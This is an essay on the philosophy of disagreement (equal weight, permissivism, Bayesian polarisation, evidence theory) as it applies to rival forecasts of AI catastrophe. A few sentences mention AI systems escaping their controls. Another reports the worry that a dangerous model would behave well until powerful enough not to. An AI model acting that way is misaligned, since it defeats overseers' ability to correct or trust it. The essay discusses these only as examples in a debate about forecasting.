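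The friend is a peer, someone as well informed, as able and as likely to be right on the question as oneself. Conciliationism is the view that people should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with them. The equal weight view is the version in which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as one's own.

Christensen argues that the disagreement is as much evidence that he has made a mistake this time as that his friend has. He proposes that people judge who is more likely to have made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. They can still dismiss some answers this way. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen could keep his answer, because he has done a simple check that she has evidently skipped, and such checks are more reliable than mental arithmetic.

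He also uses a medical example to argue for going all the way to the middle. Two doctors are choosing between two diagnoses, and each gives 65% to a different one and 35% to the other. If the first doctor knows that her colleague is slightly more reliable, she should treat the patient according to her colleague's diagnosis, even though only her own reasoning feels convincing to her. If the colleague is exactly as reliable as she is, she should presumably end up halfway between their views.

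In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends equal weight by asking what would happen over many disagreements. Suppose you and a friend judge which horse won each of a long series of races, and you consider your friend as good a judge as you are. Nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own answer every time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were clearly the better judge, even though you had only compared your answers with your friend's.

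For people who think in terms of belief rather than credence, conciliation usually means suspending judgement. Richard Feldman was struck by students who respected each other's religions and said that reasonable people can disagree, and in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* he asked what that attitude could sensibly amount to. Elsewhere, he concluded that when equally careful people have reviewed the same information and still disagree, they should all suspend judgement. On Christensen's slightly less strict view, someone who was very confident may move halfway towards a hesitant opponent and still be confident enough to believe.

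### Two different middles

When one forecaster says 45% and a peer says 55%, the middle is obviously 50%. But there are at least two reasonable ways to meet in the middle when one person puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and a peer puts it at 0.12%, the median answers of two opposed groups in a forecasting study.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 | about 10% |
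| Take the geometric mean of the odds | √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017 | about 1.7% |

The first method halves the worried person's probability and multiplies the skeptic's by more than 80. The second moves both odds by the same factor, about 14. The choice between them matters a great deal for policy, and it is obvious which method each side would prefer.

Averaging makes sense if exactly one of them has the right number and each is equally likely to be the one who does. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have probably erred by a similar factor in opposite directions. It also fits better with Bayes' rule, because the result doesn't depend on whether they combine their opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is. With the geometric mean, they get about 5% in either order.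 With the average, they get 25% if they combine first and 22% if they update first. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to careless estimates of tiny probabilities. If the skeptic had said 0.0001% instead, the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%, while the average would still be about 10%.

Philosophers' examples tend to hide this problem because their numbers are less extreme. Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 that God exists and an atheist with a credence of 0.1. He takes equal weight to mean that both should move to 0.3. The geometric mean of their odds gives 0.25, which is only slightly lower.

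Elga denies that his view generally requires averaging. He thinks each person should ask what credence they would have had in the claim before thinking about it, if they had known only that they and the other person would arrive at these figures. This is a principled answer, but applying it here requires an opinion about how forecasters go wrong when they give very low probabilities to unprecedented events.

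### Whether the original evidence still counts

In an earlier paper, Kelly argued that a person who has judged the evidence correctly need not worry about disagreement unless those who disagree have good reasons that the person missed. Christensen replied with a harder version of the restaurant case. If 17 people who are brilliant at mental arithmetic all say $45, an ordinary diner who sticks confidently to $43 is irrational, even if $43 is right. Since he can't tell from his own reasoning alone whether he has made a mistake, their answers are evidence that he has.

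Kelly now accepts that such a person should move, but not that both sides should move equally far. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. You read it correctly and arrive at 0.2, while your peer misreads it and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, and the evidence you started with no longer makes any difference. Kelly finds this strange, and it is stranger when both peers are wrong. If the evidence supports 0.3 but they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, the equal weight view implies that it is reasonable for them to settle on 0.8.

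He proposes that people should weigh all their evidence, including the fact that others read the original evidence differently. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to colleagues, who all wrongly reject it. She should become less certain, but a genuine proof is such strong evidence that it should count for more than one colleague's objection.

Kelly thinks peers' opinions count for more when the original evidence is slight and when there are more peers. Nobody has anything like a proof about superintelligence, so his view may give people in the AI debate little more licence to stand firm than Christensen's does. The opinions have to be independent, though, so a hundred people who learned the same argument from the same blog should not count as a hundred peers.

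### Disagreement about disagreement

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, and some of those who reject it are surely the peers of those who accept it. Conciliationists should then apparently become less confident in their view. Christensen accepted a version of this from the start, writing in a footnote that he might have to lower his confidence in the paper's conclusions if half of his philosophical peers remained unconvinced.

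Elga later decided that the problem was more serious. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), he imagines a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also advises readers to trust a rival magazine, which recommends a different one, so nobody can follow all of its advice. Elga therefore recommends conciliating about everything except disagreement itself. He argues that this exception is not arbitrary, because any coherent method has to avoid recommending a competitor over itself.

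Not everyone thinks Elga's exception is enough. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, presents a similar problem that he says most existing solutions do not address. Even if the exception is right, it does not justify ignoring opponents on AI, because it covers only claims about how to handle disagreement, not forecasts about AI.

### Whether the AI camps are peers

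A more practical objection is that conciliationism would leave people with hardly any opinions on controversial subjects, because intelligent people disagree about all of them. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. He counts even someone as clever and well informed as you as your peer on a question only if, before thinking it through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

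Elga's example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment and whether morality is based on rights. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion as well. Elga thinks Ann would have no neutral ground on which to judge Beth if she set aside the whole cluster of questions, though doing so might be fairer. Ann could still admire Beth's mathematics, but her view of whether mathematical ability makes someone a better judge of moral questions depends partly on her moral outlook. With so much set aside, she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so the equal weight view gives her no guidance.

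Some of the AI camps seem to be in this position. Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, whether people could control very capable systems, and how much we can learn about AI from earlier technologies. Each side can therefore expect the other to be wrong about the chance of catastrophe. They would also have trouble agreeing on a neutral test of judgement. Someone who expects AI to resemble past technologies may most trust people with good forecasting records on ordinary questions, while someone who expects a break with the past may prefer those who foresaw the recent jump in AI's abilities.

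Erdil and Kokotajlo are much closer in their views, since they differ mainly over how much AI can improve AI research without more hardware. Elga thinks people whose disagreement is that limited should often count each other as peers or near-peers and give each other's opinions significant weight. Unless one of them has a separate reason to think the other is a poor judge of this question, Erdil should raise his estimate of 20% and Kokotajlo should lower his of more than 50%.

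For the more distant camps, much depends on whether people need a reason to defer or a reason to stay confident. On Elga's view, Ann has to defer to Beth only to the extent that she already thought Beth was reliable. Christensen thinks that to stay confident, a person needs a reason, independent of the dispute, to think they are in a better position than their opponent. If neither camp can find grounds outside the dispute for judging the other, both can stay confident under Elga's rule, but neither can under Christensen's.

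Christensen's rule seems better for someone who wants to catch their own mistakes. Elga accepts that if Beth has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make Ann more confident. If Beth thinks the same about Ann, a single conversation can push them further apart without either breaking Elga's rule. His rule still helps explain how camps can persist among people who are trying to be reasonable. He adds that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind.

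### Weak arguments on both sides

Bias is one independent reason to discount an opponent's opinion. Christensen gives the example of a friend who is sure her son is the best violinist in his school. Parents tend to overrate their children, so he can discount her opinion without relying on his own opinion of the boy's playing.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, members of a Boston University lab who have different views on AI, looked for this kind of bias in the AI debate. They think Musk, Altman and Amodei probably believe their own dramatic predictions, but that everyone else should discount forecasts from people who gain so much when others accept them. They are just as suspicious of AI's critics in universities, journalism and the arts. AI threatens these people's incomes and status, and Kumar and colleagues argue that this makes them accept arguments that they would normally reject. Three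 in particular come up often:

- **AI is too unreliable for serious work.** The essay's reply is that people make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with whatever help someone would otherwise have. Many critics also have experience only with models that are years out of date.
- **Using AI is an environmental disaster.** A year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything an average American does in a year. Kumar and colleagues take the future growth of data centres more seriously, but think its net effect is unknown.
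- **AI companies stole their training data.** Artists have always learned from other people's work, and the essay argues that creators may deserve licence fees but have no right to be free of competition. Its writers are less sure about this than about the other two.

They answer each of the critics' arguments separately because they do not claim that the critics' motives refute those arguments. The essay gives the executives much less attention, spending a paragraph on their predictions without testing any of them, so it offers a reason to distrust the executives' confidence but little reason to think their forecasts are wrong. Refuting the environmental argument doesn't help assess the forecasts either, because a data centre's water use has almost no bearing on whether superintelligence is near.

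Each camp can now find a respectable reason to discount the other, such as the executives' shares or the professors' status. Cowen and Hanson suggested looking for signs of self-deception before deciding whom to disagree with, but warned that people would be tempted to pick whichever signs made their opponents look worse.

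## The view that careful people can share evidence and still differ

Conciliationism concerns what two people should do once they discover they disagree. It leaves open whether both reasoned well before then. Many philosophers think both could have, even with exactly the same evidence, and several mathematical models describe how this might happen.

### One rational answer or several

Uniqueness is the claim that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude towards any proposition. If it is true, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about an intelligence explosion despite having the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged that evidence. Permissivism is the view that evidence sometimes supports several attitudes. Permissivists can still accept that in some cases it supports only one, and agree that 50% is the only sensible credence that a fair coin will land heads.

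Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism with the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. They have read the same books and papers, and it seems harsh to call some of them irrational. A defender of uniqueness can reply that no two people share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield answers that if such small differences counted, it would be hard to say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio. The objection that people's evidence differs has more force in the AI debate, where employees of AI companies see models and test results that outsiders do not.

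Uniqueness also seems to require too much precision. In *Permissivism*, Smith (2023) asks whether there is really only one rational credence that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. The question is no easier to answer for the arrival of AGI by that date.

### White's pills

The best-known argument for uniqueness comes from the philosopher Roger White, whose 2005 paper began the current debate. In his example, someone with no evidence about a claim takes one of two pills at random. One makes people believe the claim and the other makes them disbelieve it. The person ends up believing it, but remembers the pills and so knows that the claim is no more likely to be true than false, which means they can't sensibly go on believing it.

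White thinks that, for a permissivist, studying the evidence is no better than taking a pill to form a belief. Suppose she concludes from the evidence that AI will transform society within ten years, while granting that the same evidence equally permits the opposite conclusion. Her belief then looks as arbitrary as one that came from a pill that induces one of the two conclusions. She also seems to have no reason to prefer studying the evidence, since either method would leave her with a belief that the evidence permits.

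Schoenfield replies that people have epistemic standards, which are ways of weighing evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. More than one set of standards can be rational. One forecaster might give most weight to the history of earlier technologies, and another to the recent growth in AI's abilities. The first forecaster has a good reason to refuse the pill, because it might give her a belief that is probably wrong by her standards. A pill that changed her standards as well would be no better, since she now thinks the new ones would be less likely to lead her to the truth. She can't justify her standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield points out that the same is true of believers in uniqueness.

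Smith describes two problems with this reply. The forecaster has to think that her opponents responded rationally to the same evidence but are still less likely to be right, as if she could reach the truth in some way other than responding rationally to evidence. And if people who use rational standards to assess those same standards always find them the best, nobody with rational standards could ever have grounds to doubt them.

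Kelly's reply to White starts from William James's observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. These goals conflict because a person who believes more claims misses fewer truths but risks more errors. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, adapts Kelly's example of two people with the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and is 70% confident that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding errors and is 60% confident. Kelly thinks each could regard the other as reasonable because they weigh the goals differently.

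Horowitz argues that Kelly's idea does not work for credences. Formal epistemologists score credences for accuracy, and some of their scoring rules reward boldness more than others. But under all the rules they usually accept as rational, someone who is 60% confident expects 60% to score better than any other number, so caring more about boldness gives that person no reason to move to 70%. Kelly's idea is more convincing for belief, because one person may treat a question as settled at 90% while a more cautious person waits for 99%. It could therefore explain why one reader of *AI 2027* believes its forecast and another suspends judgement, but not why Kokotajlo's number is more than twice Erdil's.

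Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec offer a third reply, which Smith also discusses. They imagine ten people who have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning. On every question, nine of them agree and are right, and one dissents and is wrong. Nobody can predict who the dissenter will be, and each person is right 90% of the time. Before they compare answers, each seems entitled to trust their own method, even if they learned it partly by luck.

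Like the conciliationists, Smith thinks that two people with equally reliable methods should suspend judgement if they find that they disagree. In her view, evidence can permit opposite conclusions, but a person who has reached one cannot rationally keep it while recognising that the other is just as rational. This may excuse the AI camps for reaching opposite conclusions, but not for keeping them after years of reading each other's work.

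### How one piece of evidence can push people apart

People can also move in opposite directions by applying Bayes' rule, without having different standards. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she thinks he is playing white, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

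Jern and colleagues worked out when two people who agree about how everything in a situation is connected can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, both people must move in the same direction. For them to move in opposite directions, another factor must also affect the evidence, and they must start with different opinions about that factor.

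They use this to reinterpret a famous 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more confident in their existing view. Psychologists have usually called this irrational.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% confident that most experts think it does not. She assumes that each study has a 90% chance of being correct if the experts are right, but that bias lowers this to 50% if they are wrong. Two studies will then contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. If she reads two studies that contradict each other, she therefore has evidence that the experts are wrong, and her confidence in deterrence rises to about 88%. When an opponent with the opposite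 starting opinions reads the same studies, his confidence in deterrence falls from 20% to about 12%.

A 1991 experiment is closer to the AI debate. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected even a safe industry to have breakdowns that engineers would contain, while opponents may have treated any breakdown as a sign of danger.

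### Two readers of the same test

Nora and Omar each think there is a 50% chance that a company's AI models are dangerous. Testers then catch one of the models misbehaving.

Nora thinks the number of catches mainly depends on how much misbehaviour there is, so dangerous models should produce more catches. Omar thinks it mainly depends on how well the company's oversight works. In his view, models become dangerous when oversight is weak, and weak oversight misses most misbehaviour. The figures are invented.

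| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catch if the models are dangerous | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a catch if they are safe | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Credence in danger before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Credence after a catch | 67% | 33% |
| Credence if the test had found nothing | 25% | 64% |

Nora thinks the catch is twice as likely if the models are dangerous as if they are not, so her odds that they are dangerous go from even to 2 to 1. Omar thinks it is half as likely, so his odds go from even to 1 to 2. They started with the same credence, saw the same event and followed the same rule, but their credences are now 33 percentage points apart.

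A third person who thinks the two accounts are equally likely would average the likelihoods, getting 0.55 and 0.5, and would move only to about 52%. So almost all of the gap comes from how sure Nora and Omar are about what causes catches. They could investigate that directly, for example by having auditors secretly give the testers models trained to misbehave and count how many the testers catch.

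The last row of the table shows how to check whether someone is reasoning this way. If a catch makes Nora more worried, a clean test has to make her less worried. Someone breaks Bayes' rule if they treat a catch as proof of danger and a clean test as proof that the model is hiding its intentions, or if they find both results reassuring.

### Drift that people can see coming

For the same reason, Nora can't expect the test to make her more worried on average. She thinks there is a 60% chance of a catch, which would raise her estimate to 67%, and a 40% chance of a clean test, which would lower it to 25%. The weighted average is 50%, where she started. The same is true of any standard Bayesian reasoner.

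In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that people can often predict how their opinions will shift. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate school at Harvard and at Oxford. He had no opinion about a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but he knew that most Oxford students accepted it and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict how each choice would affect his view. Someone choosing between a job at an AI safety organisation and one at a venture capital firm could make a similar prediction.

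Dorst thinks such drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure how they ought to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to judge whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can, so she starts out 50% confident that there is a word. If there is one, she finds it half the time and becomes certain. If there is no word, her confidence should drop to a third. If there is a word but she misses it, the string may still look like a word to her, and Dorst thinks it is then rational for her confidence to rise to two-thirds. She can't be sure which of these last two situations she is in.

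Her average credence afterwards is ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔, or about 58%. She can therefore expect to become more confident that there is a word, even though the rational response moves her closer to the truth in every case. This happens because finding a word is clear evidence, while failing to find one is ambiguous.

People find flaws more easily in arguments against what they already think. One researcher might spend years looking for ways an AI system could escape its controls, while another looks for innocent explanations of alarming test results. Each could become more accurate on most of the cases they examine, yet their views could still move far apart.

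Unlike standard Bayesian models, Dorst's allows a rational person to be unsure what their evidence supports. He counts a change of opinion as rational if the person should expect it to make them more accurate. Haley also has to respond correctly to hints that she cannot reliably recognise, which seems demanding when she has only seven seconds.

### Forgetting and mistrust

In two other models, people form lasting camps because they have ordinary limitations. In a 2019 model by the philosopher Daniel Singer and colleagues, members of a group share reasons for and against a claim, and each person's opinion depends on the total weight of the reasons they remember. With unlimited memory, they would all end up with the same reasons and the same opinion. But each person can remember only a few reasons, and when people make room for new ones by dropping those that fit badly with their overall opinion,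 the group tends to split in two.

Singer and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to use a limited memory. Their model assumes that people don't allow for reasons they have forgotten. The assumption is plausible in conversation, but less so in the AI debate, where most arguments are in writing and people can look them up.

In 2018, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall modelled mistrust among scientists. The scientists in the model choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. Each uses whichever treatment they think is better and reports the results honestly. But they give less weight to results from colleagues whose opinions are far from their own, and may eventually ignore those results. The community can then split permanently, because supporters of the new treatment keep gathering good evidence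 for it, while the doubters no longer trust that evidence and gather none themselves.

The crucial assumption is that the scientists judge a colleague's reliability only by how far the colleague's opinions are from their own. In practice, people can also check someone's methods or record. But the AI debate is similar in that people who take a danger seriously are more likely to run experiments on it, and those who doubt the danger may distrust the results because of the experimenters' views.

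These last two models show rational people disagreeing only if "rational" is defined broadly. Dorst includes both among models in which people change their opinions in ways that they should expect to make them less accurate. The models may be more useful for explaining how decent, honest people form camps than for justifying the camps' conclusions.

### Why more evidence may not settle it

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to limit how long such disagreement can last. Suppose two people assign probabilities to every possible series of observations, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. If they see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule, each should be certain that their predictions about all future observations will eventually become almost identical. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this does not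 require them to start with the same prior or know each other's opinions.

The condition about zero probabilities matters for Nora and Omar. If each is completely sure of their own account, Nora expects testers to catch misbehaviour in either 80% or 40% of tests in the long run, and Omar expects either 30% or 60%. Each has ruled out both figures the other considers possible, so they may never agree, however many tests they see.

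Now suppose each gives the other's account a 1% chance of being right. If 100 independent tests produce 60 catches, both will be more than 99% confident that the models are safe, because only Omar's account with safe models predicts a 60% catch rate. Even a little doubt about their own assumptions lets them reach agreement from the same evidence.

This works because they see a long series of comparable tests. Some questions about AI do come in a series, such as how quickly companies adopt new tools, but there will be at most one first superintelligence. Evidence from weaker systems helps only if people agree on how it bears on stronger ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that methods that work on weaker systems will necessarily work on stronger ones. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement will take. Two people who disagree about whether a system will kill everyone could still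 disagree when it is too late to prevent it.

### Philosophy in the gap

Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* says the evidence does not determine an answer because nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy. It suggests that people fill the gap with philosophy, political intuition and sometimes tribal identity.

| Question | One answer | The opposing answer |
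|---|---|---|
| Can language models be conscious? | Yes, if they process information in the right way | No, because consciousness depends on being alive |
| Should governments act before harm appears? | Yes, because some harms are irreversible | No, because nobody can predict AI well enough to write good rules in advance |
| Do capable models tend to have good values? | Often, because they absorb human values from human writing | Not necessarily, because intelligence can serve any goal |
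| Can language models find new explanations? | Yes, because discovery is a search through possible ideas | No, because it requires guesses that go beyond the training data |
| Will AI replace human workers? | Mostly not, because it makes people's remaining skills more valuable | Yes, because jobs are bundles of tasks and AI is improving at all of them |

The third disagreement best illustrates the essay's claim. Yudkowsky and Soares think of a powerful AI as an agent pursuing a goal that its makers failed to specify correctly. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute replies that a model has to represent human values to predict human writing, so developers aren't adding values to an empty system. Two people with these differing views could read the same transcript of a model behaving kindly and disagree about whether it is good news. Yudkowsky has warned that a dangerous system would have reason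 to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

The other four fit less well. Consciousness matters for how people should treat AI, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI pursue goals, not that it feel anything. The question about jobs is mostly economic. The essay mentions an economist, Alex Imas, whose optimism about office jobs depends on workers changing jobs as fast as AI automates tasks, and statisticians can measure whether they do. Discovery is also partly a matter of evidence, since the more often AI systems find explanations that do not extend existing research, the harder it is to maintain that they can't. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a question of engineering, so philosophy doesn't explain their disagreement either.

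The essay also says that people's answers to the five questions tend to go together, though any combination is possible in principle. It attributes this pattern to temperament but offers no data to show that the pattern exists. If it does, the case that the camps are reasonable is weaker, because a person's temperament is not evidence about AI. A permissivist could reply that cautious and bold temperaments are both rational. But *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* argues that, for many philosophical disputes, permissivism does not provide all the benefits its defenders claim. Tracing a dispute about AI back to a dispute in philosophy may therefore leave open whether both sides are reasonable.

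### From possible to actual

These models show that polarisation can arise among people who reason well, or nearly well, but not that the AI camps arose this way. Even for the experiments they reinterpret, Jern and colleagues claim only that the results cannot rule out their model, not that the readers of the death penalty studies made its assumptions. When they chose the probabilities at random in the kinds of model that allow polarisation, people with different starting opinions moved further apart in about 5 to 12% of trials. So the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, but it isn't the usual result.

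*Rational Irrationality* (2016) describes an experiment that tested such a model against a real dispute. Researchers told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on climate change. Americans who strongly supported free markets became less convinced that people are warming the planet. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the answers and traced this effect to a small group who actively distrusted climate scientists. This group's response was therefore consistent with their other opinions, but that does not show that their distrust was reasonable.

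A similar study of the AI camps would have to ask people, before anyone knows the result of a test, how likely they think a given result is if AI is dangerous and how likely it is if AI is not. Once the result is known, people who can explain any result as support for their own side could not supply the numbers in Nora and Omar's table.

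## The view that the evidence is too thin for probabilities

Nora and Omar drew opposite conclusions from the same test, but both could put numbers on their views. Some people doubt that anyone can usefully do this for an existential catastrophe from AI. They may consider the danger large, small or impossible to judge, but they agree that a figure for p(doom) makes a guess look like a measurement.

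Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, limit this complaint to government and don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, must explain why, and that a probability alone is not an explanation. They add that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence.

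### Past cases, theories and judgement

A forecaster can use past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement to try to justify a probability to a skeptic. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. It matters more for a one-off political event such as Greece leaving the euro, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations or with countries withdrawing from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these comparisons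 about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a human brain. Even if they are right, that doesn't help anyone estimate whether people could control AGI.

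*Dark Speculation* (2025) adds the more basic problem that analysts cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they cannot describe, and with frontier AI they may be unable even to imagine some of the outcomes that matter. A Bayesian can add a category for "something nobody has thought of", but still has to give that category a probability.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked AI experts for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as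 that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might leave people alone and look for resources in space.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of an investment strategist telling the television channel CNBC that it is 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century. The figure describes how confident the strategist feels, but viewers will naturally take it as an estimate of how likely the event is.

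### Can a track record help?

People trust some forecasters without understanding their reasons, because those forecasters have often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who is good at predicting elections isn't necessarily good at predicting alien landings. They also think a record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling from their scores which was better.

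That calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough. So researchers can detect this kind of exaggeration. It is unclear whether skill at estimating deaths from lightning would carry over to estimating the chance of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so past accuracy doesn't yet favour either the worried or the unworried.

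Even a small difference in the estimated probability of extinction matters because so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which might justify stopping AI development. A 0.01% chance means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has good evidence for preferring one estimate to the other.

### Two replies

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, although the host of the podcast Doom Debates, in the episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a person can have a credence in anything. They object to governments relying on these particular probabilities, and allow that better evidence could change their minds.

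A reader's comment below the essay is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. The reader pointed out that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asked whether the policies shouldn't help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about a subject on which they consider confident claims unjustified.

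They defend this in a footnote by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering other people without their consent could apply the same principle to the companies.

Another reader asked what the probability should assume about human efforts to prevent the disaster. For an asteroid, it makes sense to estimate the risk if nobody does anything and then decide what to do. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Two people could therefore give different figures for p(doom) because one assumes more safety work than the other.

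### How the question changes the answer

If people had definite credences about extinction, the wording of a question shouldn't matter much. To test whether it does, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity will go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked the same group the question in a different form. It gave them about ten known probabilities for comparison, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

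The institute added the examples and changed the format at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Ezra Karger, its research director, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the most extreme examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. Asking for a percentage can instead make estimates too high, because it encourages people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99.

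Comparisons with known risks can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed that it was lower than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. Her revision shows that reminding people of rare events doesn't always lower their estimates, though a single example doesn't show that one in 30 million is a better estimate for AI than 2%.

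At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and may already have settled views. But the effect was so large that one a thousand times smaller would still lower the experts' median of 3% by a factor of several hundred.

### A die with three hidden sides

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble is that people use one number to answer several questions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Not knowing how a die will land is randomness, and not knowing what is printed on its sides is ignorance. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance.

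Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. You don't know what is on the other three.

- How sure can you be of rolling a star? Only one of the six sides definitely has one, so 1/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
- How plausible is a star? Four of the six sides might have one, so 4/6.

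Lohn takes his terms from evidence theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Two of the six sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 3/6, is ignorance. If you had seen every side, both would equal the probability.

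Unlike ordinary probabilities, Belief in a claim and Belief in its negation need not add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the jury can have 80% Belief in his guilt without having 20% Belief in his innocence, because her testimony is no evidence either way if she is unreliable.

To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

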